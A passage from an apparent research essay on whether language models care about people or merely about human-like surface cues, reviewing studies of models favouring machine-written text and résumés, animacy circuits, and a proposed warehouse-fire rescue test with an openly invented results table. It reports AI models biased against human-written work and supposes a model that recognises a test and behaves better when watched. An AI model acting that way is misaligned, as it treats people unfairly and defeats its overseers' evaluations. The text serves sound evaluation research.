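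The gap was largest for products. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. Each pair of descriptions covered the same product, and the prompt asked which product to buy, not which text was better written. The models therefore seem to have treated style as a sign of product quality.

The case is weaker for scientific papers. *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), reports that human judges also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. The earlier version also explains how a habit of choosing whichever text comes first can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks the machine-written one 90 per cent of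 the time. If each pair appears in both orders, the machine-written text wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, rather than the 90% that reflects the model's real preference.

A model might prefer machine-written text because it recognises its own style, or because all the models like the same kind of prose. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the published data to separate the two. After adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was and how often each model chose machine-written text, it estimated the extra preference for a model's own writing at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points, so any favouritism towards their own writing was much smaller than their shared preference for machine-written text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how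 AI systems describe brands, but anyone can check the calculation against the public data.

These experiments measured preferences between products, papers and films. Screening job applications is closer to judging people. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models that screen résumés favour those that resemble their own output. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an early abstract, which puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68 to 88 per cent across major models, after controlling for quality. According to that abstract, models also preferred their own résumés to those written by other models. This differs from Żatuchin's result, perhaps because the tasks and models were different.

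Fluent writing is usually a sign of a person, but in these studies the models' preference for it worked against people, because machines now produce a smooth style more reliably than humans do. An AI with the same preference could find a request for help less convincing, and pass over the person who made it, because it was written in a hurry or in a second language. This is a guess, since nobody in these studies asked for help.

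### Whether models have a clear concept of a living person

An AI that cared about people would need some internal concept of a person. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looked for a related concept, animacy, in four small models. It used pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The first should end with a person, such as a doctor, and the second with a thing, such as a light.

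A model passed if it favoured words for people after one sentence and words for things after the other. Guessing would pass 25 per cent of the time, and the models passed on 45 to 50 per cent of the pairs. Punzo and colleagues then used pairs that a model had passed to search for its *circuit*, the set of internal connections that produced the difference.

Every model had an identifiable set of connections for telling people from things in these sentences. In Qwen 3 4B, fewer than 2 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce at least 85 per cent of the effect, while in the other models it took 7 to 13 per cent. Removing the 20 most important connections destroyed nearly all of the effect.

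But the circuits worked only partly in other settings. On different sentences that ended in names instead of common nouns, the complete models still gave the right kind of answer 84 to 94 per cent of the time, while the circuits alone did so 5 to 52 per cent of the time. The models evidently had more than one way of recognising people, and the circuits captured only some of this ability.

If larger models are similar, engineers can't make an AI care about people by finding a single "person" detector and connecting a goal to it. They would have to check that the goal still applied when people appeared in an unfamiliar form. The experiment tested only recognition in word completion, and all its "animate" words referred to people, so its results don't cover animals.

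Larger models may also organise these concepts differently from people. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 Mandarin speakers and five models rated 766 words on ten qualities, including animacy (how far a word relates to living things), emotion and "socialness". The researchers then used MEG recordings to test how well each set of ratings could link a storyteller's brain activity to that of 22 listeners.

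Overall, the models' ratings did this as well as the human ratings. Among individual qualities, however, the models differed from people most on animacy, emotion and socialness. More capable models generally gave ratings closer to human ones, but they didn't reliably improve on emotion or animacy. Hong and colleagues suggest that these concepts depend on bodily and social experience, which a model trained on text doesn't have.

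Participants rated single words without context, so the result doesn't show that models understand least about what matters for concern. A model could give "father" an unusual socialness score and still correctly identify fathers as people. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1. The result is still a reason to test concern directly, because good performance on language in general doesn't guarantee a human-like grasp of these concepts.

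### A test that separates people from cues

None of these experiments varied infant-like features and recorded whom a model helped. Jotautaitė and colleagues list "cuteness" among the attributes that future experiments could vary. A broader test would independently vary whether something is a person and whether it has the usual surface cues of humanness. Yang and colleagues built their dilemmas in a similar way, changing one property while holding the others constant.

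For example, a model could control a robot that moves stock around a simulated warehouse. A fire breaks out, and the robot finds one of the following in its path:

- a woman who smiles and calls out (a person with the cues)
- a man under a blanket whose illness prevents him from speaking or moving his face (a person without the cues)
- a smiling mannequin that plays a recorded voice (the cues without a person)
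- a wooden crate (neither)

Carrying any of them to safety delays the robot's work, and its instructions don't mention rescue. Because of that delay, whether the robot helps is a better measure of concern than its answer to a question about sinking boats. The table shows invented rescue rates for four kinds of model.

| What the model responds to | Woman | Silent man | Mannequin | Crate | Effect of being a person | Effect of the cues |
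|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90 points | 0 points |
| Surface cues | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0 points | 90 points |
| Both equally | 95% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 45 points |
| Mostly persons, with small errors | 95% | 85% | 15% | 5% | 80 points | 10 points |

The effect of being a person is the average rescue rate for the woman and the man, minus the average for the mannequin and the crate. The effect of the cues is the average rescue rate for the woman and the mannequin, minus the average for the man and the crate. In the last row, the effect of being a person is 90 − 10 = 80, and the effect of the cues is 55 − 45 = 10.

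The four models don't differ in how they treat the woman or the crate. Most everyday situations are like these two cases, so a model's good record in ordinary use can't show which row describes it. Yudkowsky's argument about smiles allows for the second row, while Grace's argument about small errors predicts something like the last.

Each scene should give the model enough information to tell the man from the mannequin, such as a stock list that includes the mannequin and a staff record that mentions the man's illness. If the model wasn't sure whether the mannequin was a person, rescuing it could be sensible. For example, if leaving a person to burn is 100 times as bad as wasting a trip on a mannequin, the robot should rescue anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a person.

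Researchers should also ask the model, in a separate session, which of the four are people. If it mistakes the mannequin for a woman, it has failed at recognition. The clearest sign that its concern has misfired would be if it correctly identifies the mannequin but still rescues it and leaves the man behind.

The information shouldn't be too prominent, though. If a label on the man's blanket read "this is a person", the model might respond to the label, much as the models in the disease dilemmas may have responded to mental capacity because the text stressed it. Researchers could put the same facts in different places and see whether the rescue rates change. A model might also recognize that the fire is a test and behave better than it otherwise would, so the scenes should look like its usual work.

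The number of scenes also matters. With 200 different scenes for each of the four cases, the standard error of a 10-point cue effect would be about 2 points, small enough to distinguish the effect from zero. Running a few scenes thousands of times would be less useful, because the result might depend on oddities of those scenes. Żatuchin similarly says that, in the studies of machine-written text, testing more models would help more than repeating the same comparisons.

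Even a model in the first row might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. To test this, a separate program could repeatedly adjust the mannequin's face and voice to make the model rescue it more often. If the rescue rate rose from 5 per cent to 90 per cent while the model still described the object as a mannequin, the program would have found a supernormal stimulus.

The same design would work for the baby schema. Researchers could replace the adults with babies and the mannequin with dolls, and alter the faces as Glocker and colleagues did. If two babies were in equal danger, a model might use cuteness as a tie-breaker and rescue the one with the rounder face first, since people in Golle's experiment usually chose the cuter baby for an imaginary adoption. The researchers could then put the baby with the narrower face in greater danger to see whether the model still rescued the cuter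 one first.
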